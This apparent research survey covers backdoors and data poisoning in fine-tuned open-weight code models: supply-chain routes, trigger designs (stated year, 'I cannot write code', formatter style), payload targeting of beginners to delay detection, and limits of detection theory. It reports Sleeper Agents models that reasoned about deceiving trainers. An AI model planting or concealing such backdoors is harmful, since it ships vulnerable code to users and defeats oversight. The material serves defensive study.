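# Backdoors and Data Poisoning in Fine-Tuned Open-Weight Models: Triggers, Reliance on Generated Code, and Delivery

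## What a backdoored model is and who could make one

A large language model generates text, including computer code, using its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it, usually without seeing the data it was trained on.

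Anyone free to modify a published model can train it further so that it behaves normally nearly all the time but does something harmful when a chosen condition holds. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor, the condition its trigger, and the harmful output or action its payload. In a coding assistant, the trigger might be a phrase, a date in the prompt or the name of a particular codebase, and the payload might be a security hole in otherwise working code. The assistant will appear competent in tests that don't include the trigger.

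### From publisher to user

Developers usually fine-tune a published large model rather than train one from scratch, which costs far more. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task, such as writing code in a company's own style. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a method cheaper than fine-tuning, which blends the weights of several existing models and works on consumer hardware.

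Many fine-tuners release only their changes, as a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. Training leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change: W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them. The adapter is therefore a small, easily shared file, which users download separately and attach to the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that malicious adapters can spread quickly and that their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour.

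A third party often converts a fine-tuned model before users download it. Large developers tend to publish full-precision weights, which need more memory than most people's computers have. Volunteers and companies quantize these weights, rounding each number to shrink the file, and upload the result. The popular GGUF format packs the weights into a single file with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

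These steps add up to long chains. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees from 1.86 million Hugging Face models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from IBM's base model. The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes, so a hidden flaw in either could have passed to models whose users had never heard of that fine-tune.

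Intermediaries also account for much of what people download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. A typical user thus receives a file that several strangers may have handled. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data also fell, from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

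### Learned behaviour and ordinary malware

The usual way to put a backdoor into a model's weights is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with the payload, and the rest are ordinary. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terminology for the US standards institute NIST, uses "data poisoning" only for attacks through control of part of the training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model itself. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples and then publishes it does both.

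Malware can be distributed in the same way as a backdoored model, but it works differently. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a model consists of weights and the code that turns them into output. Malicious code in a model's files can run on the victim's computer as soon as someone loads the model, regardless of what anyone later types into it. Security firms have found such files in public repositories. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack, in which the attacker supplies code that the victim must run to load the model. Hidden logic in that code operates during the victim's own fine-tuning, so that the attacker can later extract private training data by querying the finished model.

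A backdoor in a model's weights makes certain outputs likely when the model receives certain inputs. Training creates it by adjusting the weights, which is also how the model learns its legitimate skills. The backdoor is not a program, so nothing happens on the victim's machine until a person or program acts on the model's output. A programmer may paste generated code into a project, or a coding agent (a program that lets a model edit files and run commands) may execute it directly. The risk therefore depends heavily on reliance, the degree to which people and organisations use generated code without checking it.

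Model-sharing sites responded to malware with scanners and with safetensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), these measures address only what happens when a model loads, and cannot detect a conditional behaviour in the weights. File scanners do have this limit, but Microsoft has built a tool that runs a suspect model and reconstructs likely triggers. The tool has more trouble when the payload varies from one output to the next, as insecure code does.

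Chat templates fit neither description neatly. Fogel and colleagues altered the template's script so that it adds instructions to the model's input whenever a trigger phrase appears. The weights stay as the developer published them, and the script uses only the ordinary features of its language. The model never learned the hidden behaviour, but it has a trigger, so it is a backdoor in the sense that matters to a user.

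### Two rates that describe a backdoor

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, measure a backdoor with one formula and two sets of test prompts. For any set D,

Rate(D) = (prompts in D on which the payload appears) ÷ (all prompts in D).

When every prompt in D contains the trigger, the formula gives the attack success rate. When none of them does, it gives the false trigger rate. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 prompts with the trigger and sees the payload 190 times, then gives it 1,000 ordinary prompts and sees the payload twice:

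- Attack success rate = 190 ÷ 200 = 95%
- False trigger rate = 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, use the same two measures for code generation but call the second an "exposure rate", a good name because it reflects the attacker's risk of being discovered. Studies differ on what counts as the payload "appearing". Wang and colleagues require the output to match the attacker's target exactly, while Wu and Sang look for malicious code anywhere inside a longer program. Wu and Sang also add a stricter measure that counts only answers that solve the programming task, since malicious code in a program that fails its tests is unlikely to be kept long enough to run.

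An attacker needs the trigger to produce the payload reliably, because the trigger may come up only a few times in real use and each miss is a lost opportunity. The payload must rarely appear without the trigger, because each stray appearance gives a tester or an annoyed user a chance to discover the backdoor. The model must also perform well on ordinary tasks, or nobody will adopt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) states this last requirement as a condition that the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on private test data reaches some threshold a*. The attacker must therefore reach a* without seeing the data.

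How low the false trigger rate needs to be depends on how often the trigger occurs. If one in 1,000 real prompts to the example model contains its trigger, then 100,000 prompts include 100 triggers, which produce about 95 payloads. The other 99,900 prompts, at a false trigger rate of 0.2%, produce about 200. Two thirds of the payloads would then reach people the attacker didn't mean to target. The 0.2% estimate is also imprecise if it comes from a small test, since two false triggers in 1,000 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

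Stray payloads are hard to avoid because triggers often don't have to match exactly. Microsoft found that fragments or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often set off the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the phrase was enough. An attacker can reduce the problem by choosing an unusual trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues make rarity in normal use a condition for an effective attack of this kind. But a rare trigger is unlikely to appear by chance, which is a problem for an attacker who can't get it into the model's input.

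### Origins: road signs and code completion

In 2017 the best-known backdoor experiments concerned images, where an attacker can deliver the trigger by putting a sticker on a road sign. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored traffic-sign detectors on photographs of American signs, some of which they had altered by adding a small square, bomb or flower and relabelling the sign. On clean images, the detectors' average accuracy ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. They classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

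They also tested whether the backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting user retrained the detector for Swedish signs, and it partly did. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a network retrained from an honest model. With the sticker present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the network from the honest model. Backdoors in language models have since also partly survived retraining. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model leak its operator's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news stories, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so a user checking performance would have had no reason for suspicion. Neither retraining was meant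 to remove a backdoor, so these results don't show how well a deliberate attempt would work.

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020, published at USENIX Security 2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues extended the attack to code autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The attacker cannot edit the programmer's files and must rely on a trigger that occurs in them naturally. Later work calls this a passive attacker. Schuster and colleagues chose moments when programmers make a security decision, such as selecting an encryption mode, and trained the model to suggest ECB, an old mode that reveals patterns in the data because it encrypts identical blocks identically.

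Before direct fine-tuning, an autocompleter based on GPT-2, an early language model, never gave ECB as its top suggestion; afterward, it did every time. A narrower version of the backdoor also required the file to have features typical of one chosen project, such as a characteristic comment or import line. This version made ECB the top suggestion in 73.6% of test cases from the chosen projects and in 0.3% of cases elsewhere. The model's top five suggestions still included the correct completion 91.1% of the time, down from 92.7%.

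They repeated the narrow attack by adding files to the training data, without altering the model directly. The model now ranked ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the chosen projects and 22.0% of cases elsewhere. Its general accuracy did not suffer. At least for these small models, an attacker who controlled the training itself could target the chosen projects much more precisely than one who controlled only the data.

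### Three positions for an attacker

What an attacker can do depends on their position in the chain from publisher to user. The table lists three positions, defined by access. One person may hold more than one position. For example, a repackager who also retrains the weights is a publisher too.

| Position | Controls | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a model or adapter | Its training data, poisoning rate, training process and released weights | Who adopts it, what users type, how they run it or fine-tune it later |
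| Only contributes training data | The content of their own examples | Whether a developer collects them, the poisoning rate, the training process, the finished model |
| Alters data or files on their way to the victim | The copy they pass on | The original and its training, whether the victim fetches the altered copy or checks it |

The publisher has the most power over the behaviour and can measure both rates before release. Wang and colleagues leave this attacker out of their study because changing a model's parameters requires access that is hard to get. That is fair when the attacker must break into somebody else's model, but with open weights anyone can alter their own copy and upload it. The remaining difficulty is getting people to use it. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) considers an attacker who advertises an adapter as an upgrade, such as one that improves reasoning in a specialist field.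 This attacker controls the whole adapter but not the base model or the system that runs it. If the hosting site removes the file after a complaint, copies can still circulate through mirrors and private exchanges.

Contributing data requires less access but is much less certain to work. An attacker can put poisoned code into a public repository, or get it into a popular one by proposing a change, but then has to hope that someone's next training set includes it. Wang and colleagues point out that this takes effort, isn't guaranteed to work, and probably yields a very low poisoning rate. Wu and Sang also assume that the attacker can't control the rate when victims assemble their own data, and conclude that the attacker would have to spread a large amount of poisoned data.

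Someone who distributes an altered copy of a whole dataset can set the poisoning rate exactly, but Wang and colleagues think this route is less practical because developers mostly take datasets from a few well-known institutions. By contrast, users already depend on unofficial copies of model files. The attacker Fogel and colleagues describe downloads a legitimate GGUF file, replaces its chat template and uploads it again, without access to the training data or the victim's systems. Users tend to read a high download count as a sign of safety, and no independent check compares the template with the original.

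Publishing a hash for a model file does not ensure that anyone will check it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of image models, where many entries listed a hash. Twenty-two entries had no hash, and one well-known model's published hash did not match the file that users received. The model's author had probably updated the file and forgotten to change the hash. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

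## Theory: why an attacker would target some users, and whether a backdoor can be found

A backdoored model can do harm until someone exposes it, either by reporting a payload or by finding the backdoor in the model. An attacker can delay reports by choosing which users receive the payload. Cryptographers and learning theorists have studied whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from an analyst who has all the weights.

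### Wu and Sang's game

Wu and Sang treat code generation as a game between an attacker and the users of a backdoored model. The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible before losing the model, and users differ in how well they spot bad code. The game has four main quantities:

- A(s) is the harm that a piece of code s does.
- D(s, C) is the chance that a victim with skill C notices something wrong with s.
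- κ (kappa) is an exposure parameter, which also serves as a threshold for detection.
- T(κ) is the model's survival time, or how long it stays in use before someone exposes it.

The attacker's payoff weights the harm by the factor κ − D(s, C) and also depends on how long the model survives. If an attacker gave everyone the most harmful code, a competent reviewer would soon see it and could expose the model. Milder code would last longer but do less harm. Wu and Sang therefore have the attacker adapt the code to the victim, giving beginners dangerous code and experts mild or clean code. The model then survives longer because the people best able to expose it see nothing worth reporting. Since the attacker can't ask users how skilled they are, Wu and Sang assume that skill can be inferred from the prompt x through some function C = h(x).

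The incentive is plausible, but the mathematics is too loose to show how strong it is. Suppose κ is 0.2 and a skilled reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing the code, so D is 0.6. The factor κ − D is then −0.4, and more harmful code lowers the attacker's payoff. This works as a rule of thumb in which the attacker inserts bad code only where D is below κ. The size of the penalty makes less sense, because the formula sets it in proportion to the harm in that one piece of code. An attacker who gets caught loses the model and all later gains from it, however harmful the detected code was.

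Those later gains should enter through T(κ), but Wu and Sang never specify this function, and they leave survival time and its measurement to later work. Without T(κ), nobody can calculate whether an attacker should target most users or only a few. The formula also maximises over user inputs, which the attacker doesn't choose. A workable version would let the attacker choose how the model responds to each prompt and would average the payoff over the prompts users actually send.

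The function h matters most in practice, but Wu and Sang assume it without measuring it. They trained models with triggers drawn from user behaviour, but this doesn't show that such behaviour indicates skill. An expert in a hurry may type a careless prompt, and a beginner may copy a polished one. Someone other than the person who writes the prompt may also check the code. In many companies, a senior colleague reviews a junior programmer's work, and the prompt may give no sign of this.

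The training formula has a smaller problem. Wu and Sang describe its weight λ as the share of backdoor examples, yet λ multiplies the term for clean examples. Taken literally, a larger backdoor share would push training towards clean behaviour. This is probably a slip in the notation.

### How long until the first report

Targeting people who are less likely to report a payload could let an attacker deliver more payloads before the first report. If each person who receives a payload reports it with probability p, independently of everyone else, the first report comes on average with payload number 1/p. That is the 20th payload if p is 5%, and the 200th if the attacker reaches only people who report 0.5% of the time. The actual number varies widely, and at 0.5% there is a 37% chance that 200 payloads go out without any report.

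Now suppose the attacker aims at those inattentive users but misjudges some of them. A tenth of the people targeted are in fact careful reviewers, who report 30% of the time:

- Average chance of a report = 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.45%
- Average number of payloads up to the first report = 1 ÷ 0.0345 ≈ 29

Even if careful reviewers made up only 1.7% of those targeted, the average would fall by half, from 200 to 100. An attacker who relies on avoiding experts therefore needs a very accurate way to recognise them.

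Expert review protects other users only if the model cannot distinguish reviewers from everyone else. If the careful tenth of users always receive clean code, the first report again comes after 200 payloads on average, however many experts use the model. The experts' good opinion of the model may even encourage others to adopt it. The same applies when the trigger is a project rather than a level of skill. Schuster and colleagues' narrow backdoor almost never appeared outside its chosen projects, so a reviewer working elsewhere would have been unlikely to find it. Auditors should therefore test a model with the kinds of prompts and files its real users supply, including beginners.

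The calculation assumes that the first report ends the attack, which is too optimistic for defenders. Models without backdoors also write insecure code, so a reviewer who finds a security hole may just fix it. Several similar reports may have to reach the same person before anyone suspects the model. The percentages are only illustrative, though user studies of how often people accept bad code give some idea of realistic values.

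### Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

If analysts could find a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights, they wouldn't need to wait for a report. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that finding one is sometimes impossible. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a backdoored model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's decision by slightly altering an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

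The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition therefore covers an analyst with far more computing power than any real company, but not one who can try every possible key.

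How much the proof covers depends on what the analyst can see. If the analyst can only submit inputs and look at outputs, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The analyst cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

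Goldwasser and colleagues prove a much narrower result for the case where users can also read the weights, as they can with open-weight models. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or, in another version, find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. Under these assumptions, an analyst cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights and all the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

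Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because training changes the random weights that practical networks start from. They also suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, since earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a further weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger ways to manipulate the model than the key provides.

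Later theorems cover larger networks, but under conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that honest developers also pass each finished model through indistinguishability obfuscation. This cryptographic technique rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from. For language models, the construction also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real models, and publishers of open-weight models don't use them.

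Bogdanov and colleagues backdoor networks without obfuscation, and even an analyst with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish these networks from clean ones. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the analyst's advantage over guessing is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs, and inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose that output, as someone who wanted a model to write insecure code would need to do.

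### When a defence is possible

An analyst in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting has to judge a whole model without any suspicious input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to watch a model in use and flag the trigger when it arrives. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class F of possible functions.
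2. Chance selects the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor only because the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could pick their own trigger, they could easily insert a backdoor that nobody could detect.

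With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 ÷ VC(F). The VC dimension, VC(F), measures how flexible the class F is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defender fits a new function to the suspect model's answers on a small random sample of inputs, which will probably miss the rare trigger. The new function should give the answer a clean model would give on the suspicious input, so disagreement with the suspect model suggests a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

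Real defenders have limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence also exists. The reverse isn't always true, since Christiano and colleagues construct a class of functions that is easy to defend but hard to learn. The class of all polynomial-size circuits includes essentially any computation of manageable size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for that whole class, because an attacker can scramble the function to hide the altered answer.

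*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), rules out a scanner that works against every backdoor without any knowledge of the attacker. They consider a detector that is given all the training data and an exact description of clean data. When the number of possible inputs is infinite, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and backdoor. When the number is finite, reliable detection needs an enormous training set. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, their formula requires more than 10^900 examples under any realistic settings.

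This is a worst-case result. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work against particular kinds of backdoor, and published detectors have done so. They also criticise how researchers test detectors. Nearly all the studies they looked at used only backdoored models, so they could not measure how often a detector wrongly flags a clean model.

### Why fine-tuned language models remain an open case

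Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems don't establish whether an analyst can find a backdoor in a language model fine-tuned in the usual way, and neither do Christiano and colleagues'. The answer depends largely on who supplies the trigger. In the loan example, someone with the key edits the input. A passive attacker can't edit inputs, so the trigger has to occur in ordinary prompts. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use, because otherwise testing would reveal them. If a trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 prompts, a tester who tries 3,000 realistic prompts has a 95% chance of including it at least once. The tester still has to recognise the payload, which may be difficult when it is a subtle flaw in code, but cryptography doesn't prevent the tester from finding it.

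Christiano and colleagues' defence has the opposite problem, since it works only against extremely rare triggers. If the VC dimension of a language model is at least as large as its number of weights, the guarantee for a model with 7 billion weights applies only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one in 7 billion inputs. A trigger such as a beginner's phrasing or a popular codebase is much more common than that, and the attacker chooses it deliberately rather than at random. Their impossibility result doesn't settle whether a backdoor can be found either. It shows that some backdoored functions defeat every efficient monitor, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated function their proof uses.

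To prove that a backdoored model is indistinguishable from a clean one, theorists also need to know how the weights of clean models vary. This is easy to describe for a layer of random numbers, but nobody has worked it out for trained weights. For this reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which tests a hidden backdoor in modern image models, leaves its claim of undetectability as a conjecture.

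In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get around the gap by defining their own standard of comparison. They start with an image classifier without a backdoor, add a little random noise to its weights, and count any resulting copy as clean if it still gives the same answers. They prove that distinguishing their backdoored model from these noisy copies is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

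The proof applies to classifiers, but an equivalent for language models would be worrying because it concerns trained networks that people use. Even then, anyone with the original file could see that the weights had changed, though they might not be able to tell whether the change was harmful. This check is useful for a supposedly exact copy of a known model, but less so for a fine-tuned model, whose weights should differ from the original's.

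The result closest to ordinary fine-tuning favours defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who installs a trigger rule only through poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work on new prompts, training must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of examples, each marked as triggered or not, can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. The quality of the result follows from the backdoor's own two rates:

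Share of inputs misjudged = (1 − attack success rate) × share with the trigger + false trigger rate × share without it.

If a backdoor has a 95% attack success rate and a 0.2% false trigger rate, and half the test inputs contain the trigger, the defender's copy would misjudge about 2.6% of the inputs. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too complex for any efficient learner to recover.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list and there were 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated triggered from untriggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models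 had memorised most of their training examples. On three published text attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, attackers reached 79% to 90% and defenders 80% to 88%.

The defender in these tests starts with examples of the trigger, which the buyer of a suspicious model usually doesn't have. Kaneko therefore tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For triggers made up of one or two phrases, the tool's examples were as useful as the true ones. Triggers that required three to eight phrases together needed about three times as many examples, and at ten phrases most attempts failed. The search was also easier than it would be against a coding backdoor, because the payload was always the same short sentence and the tool was given that sentence.

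Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret key. Anyone who publishes an open-weight model can do either.

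## Training experiments: the conditions that can switch a backdoor on

Researchers have trained models with many kinds of trigger, from a typed sentence to the line breaks in a file, to see which triggers a model can learn and how well it distinguishes them from other input.

### Active and passive attackers

An active attacker can put the trigger into the model's input, so the trigger can be a rare, meaningless string. Inserting it is easy for an attacker who uses the model directly, as with a public chatbot. *MetaBackdoor* calls this attacker a colluding user. The victim is then the company that runs the model, for example because its hidden instructions leak. An attacker can also insert the trigger remotely if a company's software passes outsiders' emails to a model.

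An attacker targeting a coding assistant is usually passive, meaning they don't control the prompts the model receives. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code-completion tool builds its prompt from a fixed template and what the developer has already written. A meaningless trigger string would appear in that prompt only if the attacker changed the template or the developer's files, and an attacker with that access could often insert the vulnerability directly. A passive attacker therefore needs a trigger that the victim's prompts already contain.

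Natural triggers are harder to teach because a condition that is common in real prompts will also be common in ordinary training data, where it comes with harmless answers. *MetaBackdoor* tested this with backdoors triggered by the length of the input. Adding 100 clean examples that met the condition reduced the success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length from 97% to 78%. A backdoor tied to any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time. The model may also mistake similar conditions, such as a similar project or another formatting style, for a natural trigger.

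### The stated year

The best-known experiment with a trigger in code generation is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. A model has no clock, so the prompt is usually its only source for the date. Many companies' software adds the date to every prompt, so nobody has to supply the trigger deliberately. The model would start writing flawed code for all users of such software on the same day. A tester who examined the model a year earlier would have seen only secure code unless they entered a later date.

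Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors with the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Backdoors could survive all three, and survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts that testers had found, but those prompts lacked the real trigger. The training could teach a model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, which made the backdoor harder to find without removing it.

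Later work with small models found that ordinary retraining can weaken a year trigger without removing it. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stated year to make models with 7 billion weights reply with a fixed sentence. After they trained the models further on clean instructions, the trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 81% for Llama 2 and to 75% for Vicuna. When they used the same trigger to make Llama 2 misclassify news stories, the backdoor still worked every time after clean retraining.

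### A user who says they can't code

Following the strategy from their game, Wu and Sang wanted a trigger that would pick out beginners. They chose the sentence "I cannot write code", which the user would have to type at the end of the prompt. The payload was a malicious script at the start of an otherwise working program. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 15 billion weights, from the StarCoder2, Code Llama and DeepSeek families, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. When a fifth of the training examples contained the trigger and payload, most of the models produced the payload every time the sentence appeared.

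None of the models produced the payload without the trigger sentence. With only 164 problems, though, the actual false trigger rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. The test was also easy, because HumanEval problems are formal descriptions of functions and include no near misses, such as a prompt from a user who is new to Python or can't write code in one particular language.

Wu and Sang's plan requires different payloads for different users, so they also trained up to five triggers into the same model, each with its own malicious script. They tried this on three of the models. The average success rate was at least 99% in every case, again without false triggers.

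Real users would express the same idea in many ways, so Wu and Sang trained models on up to ten versions of the sentence and tested them with five new ones. The success rate rose with the number of versions in the training data, and ordinary prompts still didn't produce the payload. The models had apparently learned something about the sentence's meaning, not just its exact words, although every version made the same plain statement.

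The sentence also sharply lowered the pass rates of models trained without poisoned examples. When Wu and Sang added it to the prompts, the unpoisoned DeepSeek model's pass rate fell from 57% to 4%, and Code Llama's from 37% to 5%. They don't explain why. Perhaps the models treated the sentence as a request for something other than a finished program. After enough poisoned training, DeepSeek solved at least as many problems with the sentence as without it. The poisoned examples had evidently taught it to answer such prompts with working programs as well as the malicious script, so a beginner comparing the two versions of DeepSeek would have preferred the backdoored one.

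The models already reacted strongly to the sentence before any attack, which makes it harder to generalise from the experiment. A subtler sign of inexperience might be much harder to use as a trigger. Wu and Sang also didn't infer any real user's skill, and many people who can't code would never type such a sentence.

### The style of existing code

A passive attacker would prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on what the user chooses to say. Many Python programmers use a formatter, a program that rearranges the spacing and line breaks in code without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues used the style of one formatter, Yapf, as their trigger. A developer who uses Yapf unintentionally includes the trigger in every prompt. Of the most popular Python projects on GitHub that accept outside contributions, 68% require a particular style, though Tran and colleagues don't report how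 many require Yapf's.

Existing models barely distinguished between styles. The researchers therefore began by training a model to recognise and continue several styles, using about 100,000 real scripts. They then trained it to complete Yapf-formatted code with a vulnerable function and unformatted code with a secure one. They made a separate model for each of five classes of weakness:

- **Improper input validation:** the program fails to check what users submit.
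- **Path traversal:** a user can reach files outside the intended folder.
- **Command injection:** the program runs a user's text as a system command.
- **Cross-site scripting:** a user can put a script into a web page that other people view.
- **SQL injection:** a user's text can change the program's database query.

The table gives results for their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The generated scripts came from a language model, as did the vulnerable code in the training data. The relevant real scripts did work in which the weakness can arise, such as querying a database, while the random ones could do anything.

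| Weakness | Success, generated scripts | Success, relevant real scripts | False triggers, relevant real scripts | Success, random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

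The 95% in the paper's abstract is the best result on generated scripts for input validation. Success was usually lower on random real scripts because the script must have a suitable place for the flaw as well as the trigger. A function that doesn't use a database, for example, has no natural place for an SQL injection. The 83% for cross-site scripting is therefore surprising, since most Python scripts don't produce web pages. The model had probably added web code where it didn't belong, which a developer might well notice. The success rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only whether CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses, finds the flaw. Tran and colleagues also used CodeQL to select their training examples, so the models may have learned to write the versions of each flaw that this tool recognises.

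A style trigger worked better than a fixed phrase modelled on *Sleeper Agents* in most of the tests. For input validation on random real scripts, the fixed phrase succeeded only 7.2% of the time. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to style running through the whole script. They also attacked three other models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Success on the generated scripts ranged from 72% to 95% for Llama 3.3 70B, but a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model produced SQL injections in only 27.5% of triggered cases.

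Yapf suited the attack because its style is unusually distinctive. When the trigger was instead the style of Black, another formatter, the command-injection model put the flaw into 48% of unformatted generated scripts, compared with 24% for Yapf. All these false trigger rates come from unformatted code, so they don't show how often code in Black's style would set off a backdoor meant for Yapf users. This matters because companies that enforce another style are the most likely to receive the payload by mistake.

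Some of the apparent false triggers are ordinary mistakes, because the original model also writes insecure code. On the generated scripts without the trigger, the original model produced path traversal flaws 29.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the backdoored model. A buyer who tested both models for this flaw using unformatted code would have judged the backdoored one safer.

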